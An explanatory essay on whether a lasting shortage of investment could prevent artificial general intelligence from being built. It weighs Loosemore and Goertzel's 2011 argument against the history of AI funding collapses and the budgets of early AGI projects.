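# Could a permanent funding winter stop artificial general intelligence from ever being built?

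## What is the argument that AGI funding might never recover?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. Most software called AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In 2011 nobody had built an AGI, and few investors or governments were funding attempts.

Funding for AI as a whole has risen and fallen several times. An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply and stay low for years. The usual count is two, one from the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s, and funding recovered after both. The term was already in use in 1984, when Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened a panel discussion at the field's main American conference. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the transcript in 1985 as *The Dark Ages of AI*. It begins with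 McDermott's worst case, in which the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses within five years, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott thought even a milder version of this was unlikely, and he did not suggest that funding would never recover.

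In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AGI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel observed that investment in AGI was weak compared with investment in other kinds of science and technology. They considered whether it might stay so weak that nobody would ever build a viable prototype and no investor would ever think AGI feasible. They called this a "permanent winter" and judged it "too unstable to be believable".

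### A side question in a paper about something else

The passage fills two paragraphs of a long paper about the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines as clever as people design cleverer machines, which design cleverer ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Loosemore and Goertzel wanted to show that an explosion would very probably follow once a human-level machine existed. By an explosion they meant a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times higher, even if it took a century. They treated the question of whether anyone could build the first such machine as a separate debate, and they left their own arguments about it aside.

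The plan of the paper comes from the futurist Anders Sandberg. At a workshop on intelligence explosions he had noticed how confident people were about the speed of the process, some expecting it to outrun society's ability to adapt and others expecting it to be slow enough for several superintelligent machines to emerge. In a post to the Extropy email list, which Loosemore and Goertzel date to 19 January 2011, he asked what would most limit the rate at which intelligence can amplify itself. He offered seven candidates:

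- the economic growth rate
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, through experiments and contact with an environment
- the complexity of software
- hardware demands against the hardware available
- bandwidth
- delays due to the speed of light

Loosemore and Goertzel treated growth and investment together as their first objection, then worked through the rest. They also added one that Sandberg had not listed, that human-level intelligence might need a quantum computer.

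Sandberg asked how fast the process would go and assumed that it had a starting point. Investment would be a bottleneck in his sense if a human-level system already existed and its owners could not afford the hardware to improve it. A permanent winter would prevent that system from ever being built. Loosemore and Goertzel raised this possibility only after addressing Sandberg's bottleneck, as an "interesting question left open" by their answer.

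### Money after the machine and money before it

They argued that if someone creates a human-level AGI that understands its own design, it will "almost surely" attract significant investment. A system that could understand and improve its own software could do the same for other software, so the software industry would want it. Finance, where automated programs already did most of the trading on American markets, would want it too, as would armies and intelligence services. Rival governments would try to finish the technology "before the other side does", with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. They expected even Japan, whose economy was stagnating at the time, to fund it.

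They also considered the telephone and the phonograph, whose potential people largely failed to see at first. They did not expect AGI to be overlooked in this way, because a technology that visibly works now gets wide publicity and ample investment. Their one condition was that technologically advanced nations with working research sectors continue to exist.

This strong claim is fairly easy to accept, because by then investors can see the machine work. But it doesn't address the years before there is a working machine to show them. A reader could agree with everything about Japan and Apollo and still believe that nobody will ever pay for the first system.

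Loosemore and Goertzel claimed much less about those earlier years. They found it hard to believe that funding would never come, but did not argue that it was sure to. They called the matter "hard to gauge" and their own opinion, as AGI researchers, "clearly biased". The admission of bias deserves some weight because Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that was looking for programmers and funds, and anyone in that position has reason to believe, and to tell others, that money is coming.

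### How a lack of money could sustain itself

The argument is that low funding for AGI would perpetuate itself. Investors put little money into AGI, so researchers make little progress and nobody builds a working prototype. Without a prototype, investors go on believing that AGI is not feasible and continue to invest little. Loosemore and Goertzel put the argument in one sentence and left the last step, from disbelief back to low investment, implicit.

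The loop could persist even if AGI were possible and not especially difficult to build. The investors' belief could be wrong and still survive, because they decline to fund the only work that would produce evidence against it. The loop is strongest for a technology that earns nothing until it is nearly complete. If each stage of development yields something to sell, the proceeds can fund the next stage, and outside investors' beliefs matter less.

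The 1984 panel had already disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to lost funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected it to, because large companies were setting up AI groups and filling them with people who had little training in the subject. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense, and government support would suffer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that broken expectations had this effect. He considered four things people might be wrong about: which tasks AI systems could do, how little training it took to build one, how often such projects succeeded, and how seldom the finished systems made mistakes. In each case, he thought, people who learned the truth would be better informed and would not abandon AI.

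John McDermott's argument depended on a reasonable share of the projects turning out to be useful. Commercial AI in the 1980s could hope to meet that condition, because a program that fell short of its advertising might still save its owner money. AGI is in a worse position because a partly built general intelligence may be useless, which would leave no modest successes to keep disappointed investors interested. His optimism therefore applies to AGI only to the extent that its builders can turn unfinished work into products.

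### Three replies

Loosemore and Goertzel began by tracing investors' distrust to premature claims that AI researchers had made in the past, and they thought that the climate "already seems to be changing". They gave readers in 2011 no evidence of this change, citing no sums, investors or new programmes, but AI funding did grow rapidly in the years that followed. Their diagnosis is more useful than their forecast. If investors stay away because of broken promises, and not because of anything they know about AGI, their reluctance should fade over time, though new broken promises could bring it back.

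The next reply is a fallback, in case the thaw "turns out to be illusory". Loosemore and Goertzel found it hard to believe that AGI would not eventually get an investment boom like the internet's in the late 1990s. One burst of enthusiasm would be enough if it were large enough and lasted long enough for somebody to build a prototype. This argument depends largely on the word "eventually". Given unlimited time, an event that is unlikely in any one year becomes very likely to happen at some point, but only if the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero.

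The comparison with the internet is weaker than it looks, because by the late 1990s the internet already worked and had millions of users. Investors were betting on what companies could do with it. In a permanent winter, the difficulty is raising money before AGI exists. A closer precedent would be a boom in a technology that nobody had yet shown to be possible.

In their last reply, they claimed that progress in related fields (computer science, programming languages, simulation environments, robotics, computer hardware, neuroscience and cognitive psychology) was steadily reducing the effort needed to implement advanced AGI designs. The investment required would therefore keep shrinking. Other people pay for most of this progress for their own reasons: buyers of computers pay for faster chips, and video game players pay for better simulated worlds. An AGI project with the same small budget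 every year could then do a little more each year, even if its potential backers remained as sceptical as ever.

Goertzel's own work that year shows that progress in a neighbouring field makes AGI easier to build only once an AGI designer can use it. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he described a plan to let OpenCog learn in a simulated preschool. He had put the plan off mainly because sand and Play-Doh are hard to simulate; he thought the AI could probably cope. His team settled for a world made of blocks, modelled on the video game Minecraft. Better simulation tools would have removed that obstacle without any work on his part. Neuroscience is also on the list of allied fields, but Goertzel told Dambrot that his approach did not rest on it, primarily because too little was known for it to guide the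 design of an AI.

The phrase about implementing "advanced AGI designs" also presupposes that somebody has a design that would work, so that only labour and computing are still needed. Loosemore and Goertzel each believed that they understood much of the technical work, and they said they would keep this belief out of the argument, but they seem to rely on it here. Faster computers make it cheaper to build a known design and to try unproven ones, but they do not guarantee that anyone will find the right one. The funding required could also fall every year without ever falling to what a neglected field can afford.

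Even so, the reply about allied fields best explains why they called the winter "unstable". The replies about a thaw and a boom both depend on investors changing their minds, but this one doesn't, because enough progress from outside the loop would produce a prototype whatever investors believed.

Early critics did not address the passage. A discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, contains objections about software and discovery. One is that designing better hardware may involve computations so hard that each improvement yields less than the one before. Another is that new knowledge depends on data and luck, which intelligence can't replace. The paper then became a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited for Springer, with a 2012 copyright. The chapter included a commentary by Peter Bishop,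 a professional futurist, whose method was to identify the assumptions a forecast needs and ask whether the alternatives are plausible.

Bishop's commentary on Loosemore and Goertzel accepted, as the premise of the exercise, that humans had already created an AGI. He doubted that it would have to understand its own design. Humans do not understand theirs, and if the AGI were a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, its makers might not understand it either. He questioned whether the intelligence explosion would begin with a single machine, since a team of machines seemed more likely. He also thought the predicted speed was a stretch, because the one presumed case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence had taken some 50,000 years. He did not discuss funding, and the replies to the permanent winter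 argument were published unchallenged.

### What counts as AGI money, as a prototype and as never

Loosemore and Goertzel were writing about funding for AGI, which is a much smaller category than funding for AI. In 2011 the two had diverged, with banks paying for trading software while AGI researchers struggled to find sponsors. However, they are hard to count separately. Goertzel told Dambrot that his AGI work had so far been funded largely through applications for particular markets, not pure research grants. His project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, to which the Hong Kong government and his own company Novamente both contributed, was supposed to put an OpenCog character into a commercial video game and so earn money for further research. Anyone counting AGI investment that year could easily have missed it. Renaming projects, as in Drew McDermott's worst case, would also make funding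 easy to miss, since research can continue under a label that no longer mentions AI.

A funding winter confined to AGI would therefore not end all work on it. As long as customers buy narrow AI, some of the people who make it will use the income, staff or computers to work on something more general. A winter that covered all of AI would prevent this, but it would have to be far broader than the shortage Loosemore and Goertzel described.

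Loosemore and Goertzel also had two machines in mind. One was a prototype, which here means a working system general enough to convince investors that AGI is feasible. The other was what they called a "self-understanding, human-level AGI", a system that understands its own design and is good enough at research to improve it. They dated the start of the explosion to the day when such a system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". They allowed that a machine that could run a household might meet the bare minimum for AGI and still be useless in the laboratory.

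The household machine would still end the winter, because the loop breaks as soon as investors see something that changes their minds, and a general-purpose robot servant would surely do that. So a permanent winter has to prevent every system that investors would find convincing, including those that fall short of the self-understanding system. Loosemore and Goertzel blurred this distinction. They posed the question about prototypes, but their reply about allied fields was about the investment needed to reach the "explosion-enabling level", which is the harder target. Their reply still holds if a prototype costs less to build, as it presumably does.

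How far costs must fall depends on the investors. Those who remember many broken promises may ask for a more impressive demonstration, which costs more. Distrust can therefore prolong a winter both by reducing the money available and by raising the standard a prototype has to meet.

Finally, the argument requires the funding winter to be permanent. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote of a situation that continues "indefinitely", in which no investor "ever" believes. They cited a survey of researchers at a 2009 AGI conference, admittedly a biased sample, in which a majority thought a self-understanding system could arrive by the middle of the century and many others thought it would take much longer. A funding drought that moved the date from 2050 to 2150 would matter enormously to everyone alive in between, but it would still be a delay. The argument requires that no government, company or rich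 individual in any country ever pays for enough work to produce a prototype. Evidence that investors are sceptical today, or could remain so for fifty years, doesn't establish that. A single exception would refute the claim, though it would probably need to be large, since Loosemore and Goertzel thought it very unlikely that a lone inventor would build the first self-understanding AGI.

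## What happened to AI research when its funding collapsed before?

Sponsors have withdrawn from AI research several times, so its history offers a partial test of the loop that Loosemore and Goertzel described, in which low funding and slow progress keep each other going. The usual chronology has two general winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and an earlier collapse that affected only machine translation. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was a general winter in the 1970s and thinks the slump that began in the late 1980s lasted about two decades.

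### Machine translation after 1966

During the Cold War, the American government wanted computers to translate Russian documents. In a 1954 demonstration, researchers from IBM and Georgetown University had a machine translate 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers wrote about a "bilingual machine". Progress after that was slow, so the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to investigate. In 1966 ALPAC concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The government had spent about 20 million dollars by then. American funding for machine translation then dried up, as Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). The field had few sponsors, so researchers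 had almost nowhere else to seek money once those sponsors lost faith.

Machine translation revived about twenty years later, in the late 1980s, when a group at IBM applied statistical methods to it that they had developed for speech recognition. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, describes the results as spectacular. IBM had gone into speech recognition in the 1970s because it hoped to sell more mainframe computers, so it had paid for the methods before anyone needed to persuade it that machine translation was worth another try.

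### Britain and the Pentagon in the 1970s

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI that it had commissioned from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. According to Haigh, its purpose was to justify ending support for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of research that helped to analyse how the brain functions, but he opposed ambitious attempts to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. One of his objections was that methods that search through possible combinations can solve a toy example and fail on a real problem, because the number of combinations grows so fast with the problem's size. British AI research shrank to a few universities and did not revive on a large scale until 1983, when the government launched the Alvey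 programme with about £350 million.

Lighthill was willing to keep the parts of AI research that promised useful machines or better psychology, but he recommended against the part that aimed at general intelligence.

In the United States, the main sponsor of AI research was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to deliver particular results. Two things ended this arrangement. The first was a law Congress passed because it was worried, during the Vietnam War, about military influence over universities. The law barred the agency from funding research that had no direct military use. Haigh dates it to 1973, while other accounts point to an amendment of 1969.

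The other was disappointment. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) starts with a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Garvey argues that predictions like these won funding from ARPA, later renamed DARPA, and that the agency cut it when the machines failed to appear. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the previous one, so they promised more. Moravec said the agency cut contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". DARPA also ended a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon. It had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but got one that understood English only if the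 speaker used the words in a particular order.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but disappointment is the more likely of the two to make a winter permanent. Sponsors who have concluded that the work is hopeless will refuse to fund it whatever the law allows. Congress did not pass its law because it doubted that AI would work, so researchers who lost a sponsor to the law could look for another. The National Science Foundation did take over more of the country's basic research in these years.

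### More researchers, less money

Haigh thinks it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one controversial laboratory had much effect on sponsors abroad. To check whether the field shrank, he looked up the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what most writers treat as the darkest years, it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in a large collection of English texts throughout the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age.

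These figures measure interest in AI, which can rise while funding falls. Anyone could join SIGART without holding a grant. Haigh allows that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered, but he disputes that their experience was typical. He suggests that researchers at those laboratories wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches that later shaped how the period is remembered.

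Teaching probably helped support the field as it grew. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. In 1978 the ACM's model curriculum recommended an elective course on AI. A university that offers such a course has to pay someone to teach it, whether or not DARPA funds that person's research. The salary won't cover a large computer or a team of programmers, but it does keep someone working on the subject.

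### How fear of Japan brought the money back

Part of the next boom came from a product called the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions with hand-written if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who did most to promote the idea, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement. The standard example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It used 480 rules at first to turn customers' requirements into a specification the factory could build. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than 40 million dollars a year, although some accounts give that sum as the total for six years.

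Governments also had Japanese competition to worry about. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop new kinds of computer and AI software to run on them. Garvey puts its budget at $500 million, and other accounts put it at $850 million. In a 1983 book, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a bid for industrial dominance and called for a national effort in response. Garvey points out that the project was basic research, with no plans for commercial products.

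The campaign still worked. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a budget of about a billion dollars over ten years. The European Community followed with ESPRIT, which had 1.5 billion dollars over five years, and Britain launched Alvey. Adding the Japanese project at Garvey's figure brings the total of announced public money to about 3.5 billion dollars, though much of it was for chips and computing in general.

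This history gives some support to Loosemore and Goertzel's belief that a boom will eventually come. Governments that had seen the promises of the 1950s fail funded AI research again within about ten years, partly because they had misread what a competitor was doing. They had seen expert systems, but nobody had shown them anything close to general intelligence.

However, the boom did not produce a prototype of AGI. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began at an American industrial consortium formed in response to the Japanese project. Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc never reached that point, partly because his team could not build a single consistent body of knowledge. When the consortium began to fail in 1994, a private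 company took over the project, which has since grown to 30 million rules. Cyc had patient sponsors during the boom and continued through the winter, so its difficulty seems to have been its design, which more money would not necessarily have fixed.

### The bust after 1987

DARPA had sold Strategic Computing to Congress with promises of military applications. The plan assumed that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers improved. By 1985 the agency had spent 100 million dollars on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took charge of the DARPA office that ran the programme. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. At the end of that year the agency abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. Federal budget cuts also played a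 part. Roland and Shiman wrote in *Strategic Computing* (2002, quoted in Haigh) that DARPA's leaders decided to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing. Some of the money therefore moved from AI to computer hardware, one of the allied fields on Loosemore and Goertzel's list.

Private customers left for more practical reasons. Several start-ups had sold expensive workstations for running Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work, and the half-billion-dollar market for Lisp workstations collapsed within a year. Falling hardware costs had ruined a large part of the AI industry, though Loosemore and Goertzel later counted on them to make AGI easier to build.

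Sales of expert-system software also slumped. Companies had bought it to reduce their need for experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its own expert systems. Few other firms could afford that, especially since the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. Haigh compares this with relational databases, which also began as university and industrial prototypes and reached the market through start-ups in roughly the same period. Database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. The comparison suggests that customers were judging expert systems on their merits rather than simply turning against new software.

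Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, roughly when its ten-year plan was due to finish. It was a disappointment because it had not produced machines that could converse, translate and reason like people, but the government had not suddenly cut it.

In his Communications of the ACM column on the period between the AI booms, Haigh measures the length of the slump mainly by attendance at AI conferences, which he reports peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. By 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English texts less than a third as often as it had at the peak, and the rate was still falling. Garvey places the low point in 1996, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue, and sees Deep Blue's victory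 a year later as the start of a recovery. On either account the slump continued for years after 1993, when many histories end it.

### What the 1984 panel predicted

Writers on AI winters often describe a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, sponsors make severe cuts, and serious research ends. An encyclopedia entry, *AI winter*, links this chain to a 1984 panel and credits the warning there to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky.

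The transcript that McDermott and colleagues published does not support this. Minsky was not on the panel. His name comes up because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop mentioned that both of them had advised a seminar that the novelist Isaac Asimov held earlier that week. Other accounts name John McDermott instead of Minsky, but he was the panelist who doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. Nobody at the session set out the four steps, which seem to come from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. Schank rejected one of them outright, calling the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and thought that sponsors would listen to big business.

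Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected failures and a shake-out among companies, but he thought there would be enough successes for government funding to continue and probably grow. A member of the audience reminded him that DARPA had already funded speech recognition in the early 1970s, judged it a failure and cut it back. Ohlander replied that the speech programme had lost out to newer projects, and that the chance of this happening again was "nil". The cuts to Strategic Computing began three years later, though speech recognition was the part of Strategic Computing that did well.

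The four-step prediction was only partly right. Researchers were uneasy in 1984, even while sponsors were spending heavily. The press seems to have mattered little, because DARPA's managers were disappointed in projects they had paid for and companies had tried expert systems themselves. Published discussion fell sharply in the 1990s, after the first cuts. Those cuts were severe, but serious research continued.

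Drew McDermott's own worst case, which ended with researchers renaming their projects, was more accurate. Most of it happened within about eight years, although AI funding became scarce rather than disappearing entirely.

John McDermott had argued that customers would stay loyal as long as a fair share of AI systems proved helpful. His own system, XCON, was helpful, and Digital kept it. But he had left out the cost of maintenance, which made such systems a poor investment for most other companies. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. He hoped that applied work would become a separate, self-sustaining field, leaving researchers free to concentrate on research. The applied work did split off, but researchers found grants harder to get and so had fewer openings for graduate students.

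### The same work under other names

In the 1990s, companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic", and similar programs became central to network security. Some development teams inside large firms survived by no longer calling their work AI. Haigh has found no sign that AI courses disappeared from universities or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other parts of computer science.

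Speech recognition had become separate from AI even earlier. DARPA had treated it as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not. IBM's researchers gave up trying to write down the rules of English and had a program estimate from text which word was likely to follow which. They needed far more machine-readable text than was then easy to find. Their best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech.

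Neural networks, which learn from examples, were separated from AI for even longer. The American military had paid for early versions in the 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how little a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise. Funding for neural networks became hard to find, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had largely dropped the approach. Elaine Rich dismissed it in two sentences in her 1983 textbook.

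Psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers kept working on neural networks, usually under the name of pattern recognition or machine learning. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers by working backwards from errors in the output to correct the connections. Bell Labs applied the method to handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. Commercial cheque-reading machines began using the technology in 1996. Neural networks nevertheless remained marginal until the 2010s, and by then many of the people who worked on them did not want to rejoin AI. When Michael Wooldridge invited machine-learning specialists to help run the main European AI conference in 2011, few were interested.

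These cases support the reply about allied fields more strongly than anything Loosemore and Goertzel cited. IBM wanted to sell mainframes, the Postal Service to sort letters, and banks to clear cheques. They all paid for methods that AI later adopted, without needing to believe in general intelligence. The renaming also complicates Haigh's evidence, because a count of how often authors wrote "artificial intelligence" will exaggerate the winter if researchers were avoiding the phrase. His attendance figures are less affected because they combine many conferences, but they may not fully cover pattern recognition, which had its own research community.

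AI research survived under other names, but the work that found customers was narrow. Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and that researchers had retreated into specialised problems.

### South Korea's different timetable

The slump also didn't reach every country. *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) describes researchers who came home in the mid-1980s, mostly from American universities, and founded the country's first AI association. They had seen enthusiasm turn to disappointment in the United States, and they organised lectures to warn against inflated expectations. They chose a local problem, teaching computers to read handwriting in Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Conventional methods worked poorly because many of the characters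 look alike, so some of the researchers turned to neural networks. The military government was promoting computing, partly to strengthen its claim to rule, and both government and industry paid for AI research. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, with 300 papers from twenty countries.

Haigh, citing Shin, says that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Shin's evidence is better for publications than for funding. Her chart counts books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", which will include some neuroscience, and the number of books falls sharply in some years. She names the sources of funding but gives no totals. She also cautions in the abstract of *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* that AI there "was not always flourishing".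 The case still shows that researchers in one country could find sponsors while those in the United States were losing theirs, which a permanent winter would have to prevent everywhere.

### Do winters always end?

There have been too few AI funding collapses to show that funding always recovers. The usual chronology gives two general winters and two recoveries, but if Haigh is right about the 1970s, there has been only one of each. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened on all n occasions so far, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of its happening next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is two-thirds after one recovery and three-quarters after two. These figures illustrate how little one or two recoveries can establish, but they aren't serious estimates for AI, because a good deal else is known about it.

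The cases are also a biased sample, because a field that is thriving now has recovered from all its earlier winters. If AI had never recovered after 1987, few people would now be writing histories of its booms and busts, and those who did would probably call the episode a failure rather than a winter.

Expert systems, the approach that collapsed in the late 1980s, never regained their place as the leading form of AI, although rule-based programs are still in use. The revival came from neural networks, which most AI researchers had abandoned before the expert-systems boom began, and which drew investors back after a striking result in image recognition in 2012. It doesn't matter for AGI which approach succeeds, but the recovery depended on an alternative being available and on somebody having funded it in the meantime.

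The reasons AI research recovered are therefore better evidence about whether a funding winter could be permanent than the number of times it recovered. Universities kept paying teachers, companies bought narrow products, and governments in different countries had different priorities. Each of these could support research without a sponsor who believed in AGI, and there is no obvious reason they would all stop at once.

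None of this guaranteed money for research on general intelligence. Lighthill had opposed that part of the field in 1973, and by the 1990s most researchers had left it for narrower problems. When Loosemore and Goertzel wrote in 2011, attendance at AI conferences was close to its old peak, but investment in AGI was still weak. By then, apart from a few projects such as Cyc, AGI research had been short of money for most of four decades, far longer than either of the winters in the usual chronology.

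## Why did investors stay away from AGI, and what brought them back?

There is no reliable total for global spending on AGI in the 2000s, partly because researchers did so much of the work inside projects with other purposes. The surviving budgets of a few projects suggest that the field had little money when Loosemore and Goertzel wrote in 2011.

### What AGI projects lived on

Goertzel's company Webmind employed a 45-person AGI research team from 1998 to 2001, during the internet boom, and then collapsed. Some of the team carried on as the Real AI Institute, which appealed on its website for $500,000 in donations by the end of August 2001 to cover a year's living expenses for two scientists in the United States and about a dozen others. They expected to launch a "baby digital mind" by the end of March 2002. Loosemore and Goertzel later used the internet boom as their model for an AGI boom,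 and it had already supported this sizeable AGI team. Webmind's team did some prototyping, which Goertzel considered valuable, but did not build a working human-level AGI.

By October 2010 Goertzel had published a more detailed budget on his blog, in *What would it take to move rapidly*. It called for a team of 33, mostly experienced programmers, at an average cost of $130,000 a year each. Computers and an office brought the total to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Moving the project to Brazil or China would halve the cost, and hiring more people locally might bring it down to $10 million. He bet that the team could build an "AGI toddler" in five years, meaning a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks.

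He actually had much less. In an interim report on his Hong Kong project, OpenCog (2011) put his company's share of the funding at 10%, or about $40,000, which implies a budget of roughly $400,000. The Hong Kong government paid the rest, along with two extra salaries. Half of the company's share came from Humanity+, a futurist charity, which had received the money from the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. OpenCog wrote the report for that foundation and mentioned in it that the other $20,000 had come due several months earlier than expected. *AGI Toddler Project*, an undated draft proposal by Goertzel and Yu, offered a "human toddler level" system by 2015 for $3 million in total.

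These estimates might have worried a potential backer. The expected date had slipped from 2002 to about 2015, and the price had gone from $500,000 to $25 million and, in the draft, to $3 million. Goertzel could reply that nobody had ever paid for the full programme. He estimated that his team had implemented about 40% of the design, and said they had chosen those parts largely because they were useful to paying customers.

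Other AGI groups depended on rich individuals too. Jeff Hawkins, who made his fortune from the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 to build software based on theories of the brain, and paid for much of it himself. Vicarious, a Californian start-up with similar aims, raised $15 million in 2012 from investors including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

DARPA tried something close to AGI in the same period. Its programme on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) asked teams to design software around the way parts of the brain work together. The first phase began in October 2005 and was due to run until November 2006, according to Rutgers' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*. The designs were supposed to be built and tested in later phases. In March 2007 the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, reported that DARPA had cancelled the programme,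 according to a summary in The Kurzweil Library, *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (2007). But Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) described the second phase as under way that August. The cancellation seems more likely, since Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, who compared BICA to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, was already speaking of it in the past tense when the Star-Ledger quoted him.

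DARPA was still willing to pay for AI with a clearer use. Over five years from 2003, it reportedly spent about $150 million on a programme to develop software assistants that could learn to help with office work. The start-up behind Siri, the voice assistant that Apple later bought, grew out of that programme.

### Why potential backers refused

Loosemore and Goertzel blamed investors' reluctance on premature claims by earlier AI researchers. Goertzel's account of his own fundraising, written five months before their paper, points to a different problem. He had spoken to a fair number of people who could have paid for his whole project. Many respected it, and he thought they would have funded it if they had been confident it would succeed.

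Investors had no easy way to become confident in AGI. An AI expert at their local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for his optimism, forecast it for 2029, and Goertzel supposed that investors who read him would start worrying about it in about 2025. Goertzel's own book on his design ran to 900 pages and contained no proof that it would work. He concluded that, without some luck, AGI would need a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously. But he needed serious funding to build the demonstration. He called this a "chicken-and-egg problem", and a permanent funding winter would require the same loop.

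He had some evidence that academics were sceptical. In July 2006, Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that gave the field its name. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) records that DARPA was one of the sponsors. In a poll there on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

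This poll is weak evidence about what experts believed, though writers often cite it as expert opinion. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the respondents as handpicked academics, most of whom did not work on AGI. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* calls the poll seemingly informal and says the number of participants is unknown. It also reports two doubts from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about AI forecasts: many of the respondents were probably college students, and some may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness. Someone who read the phrase that way could answer "never" and still expect machines to do all human intellectual work. The poll does fit Goertzel's complaint about the advice his contacts were likely to hear.

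Venture capitalists treat a technology that is more than 50 years away much like one that will never be built. A venture fund invests other people's money for a fixed term, often about ten years, and then has to return it with a profit. An investor who wants 25% a year needs about nine times the original stake after ten years, but about 7,500 times after forty. The required payoff is larger still if the project is likely to fail. AGI might eventually be worth that much, but the fund's investors would want their money back decades earlier.

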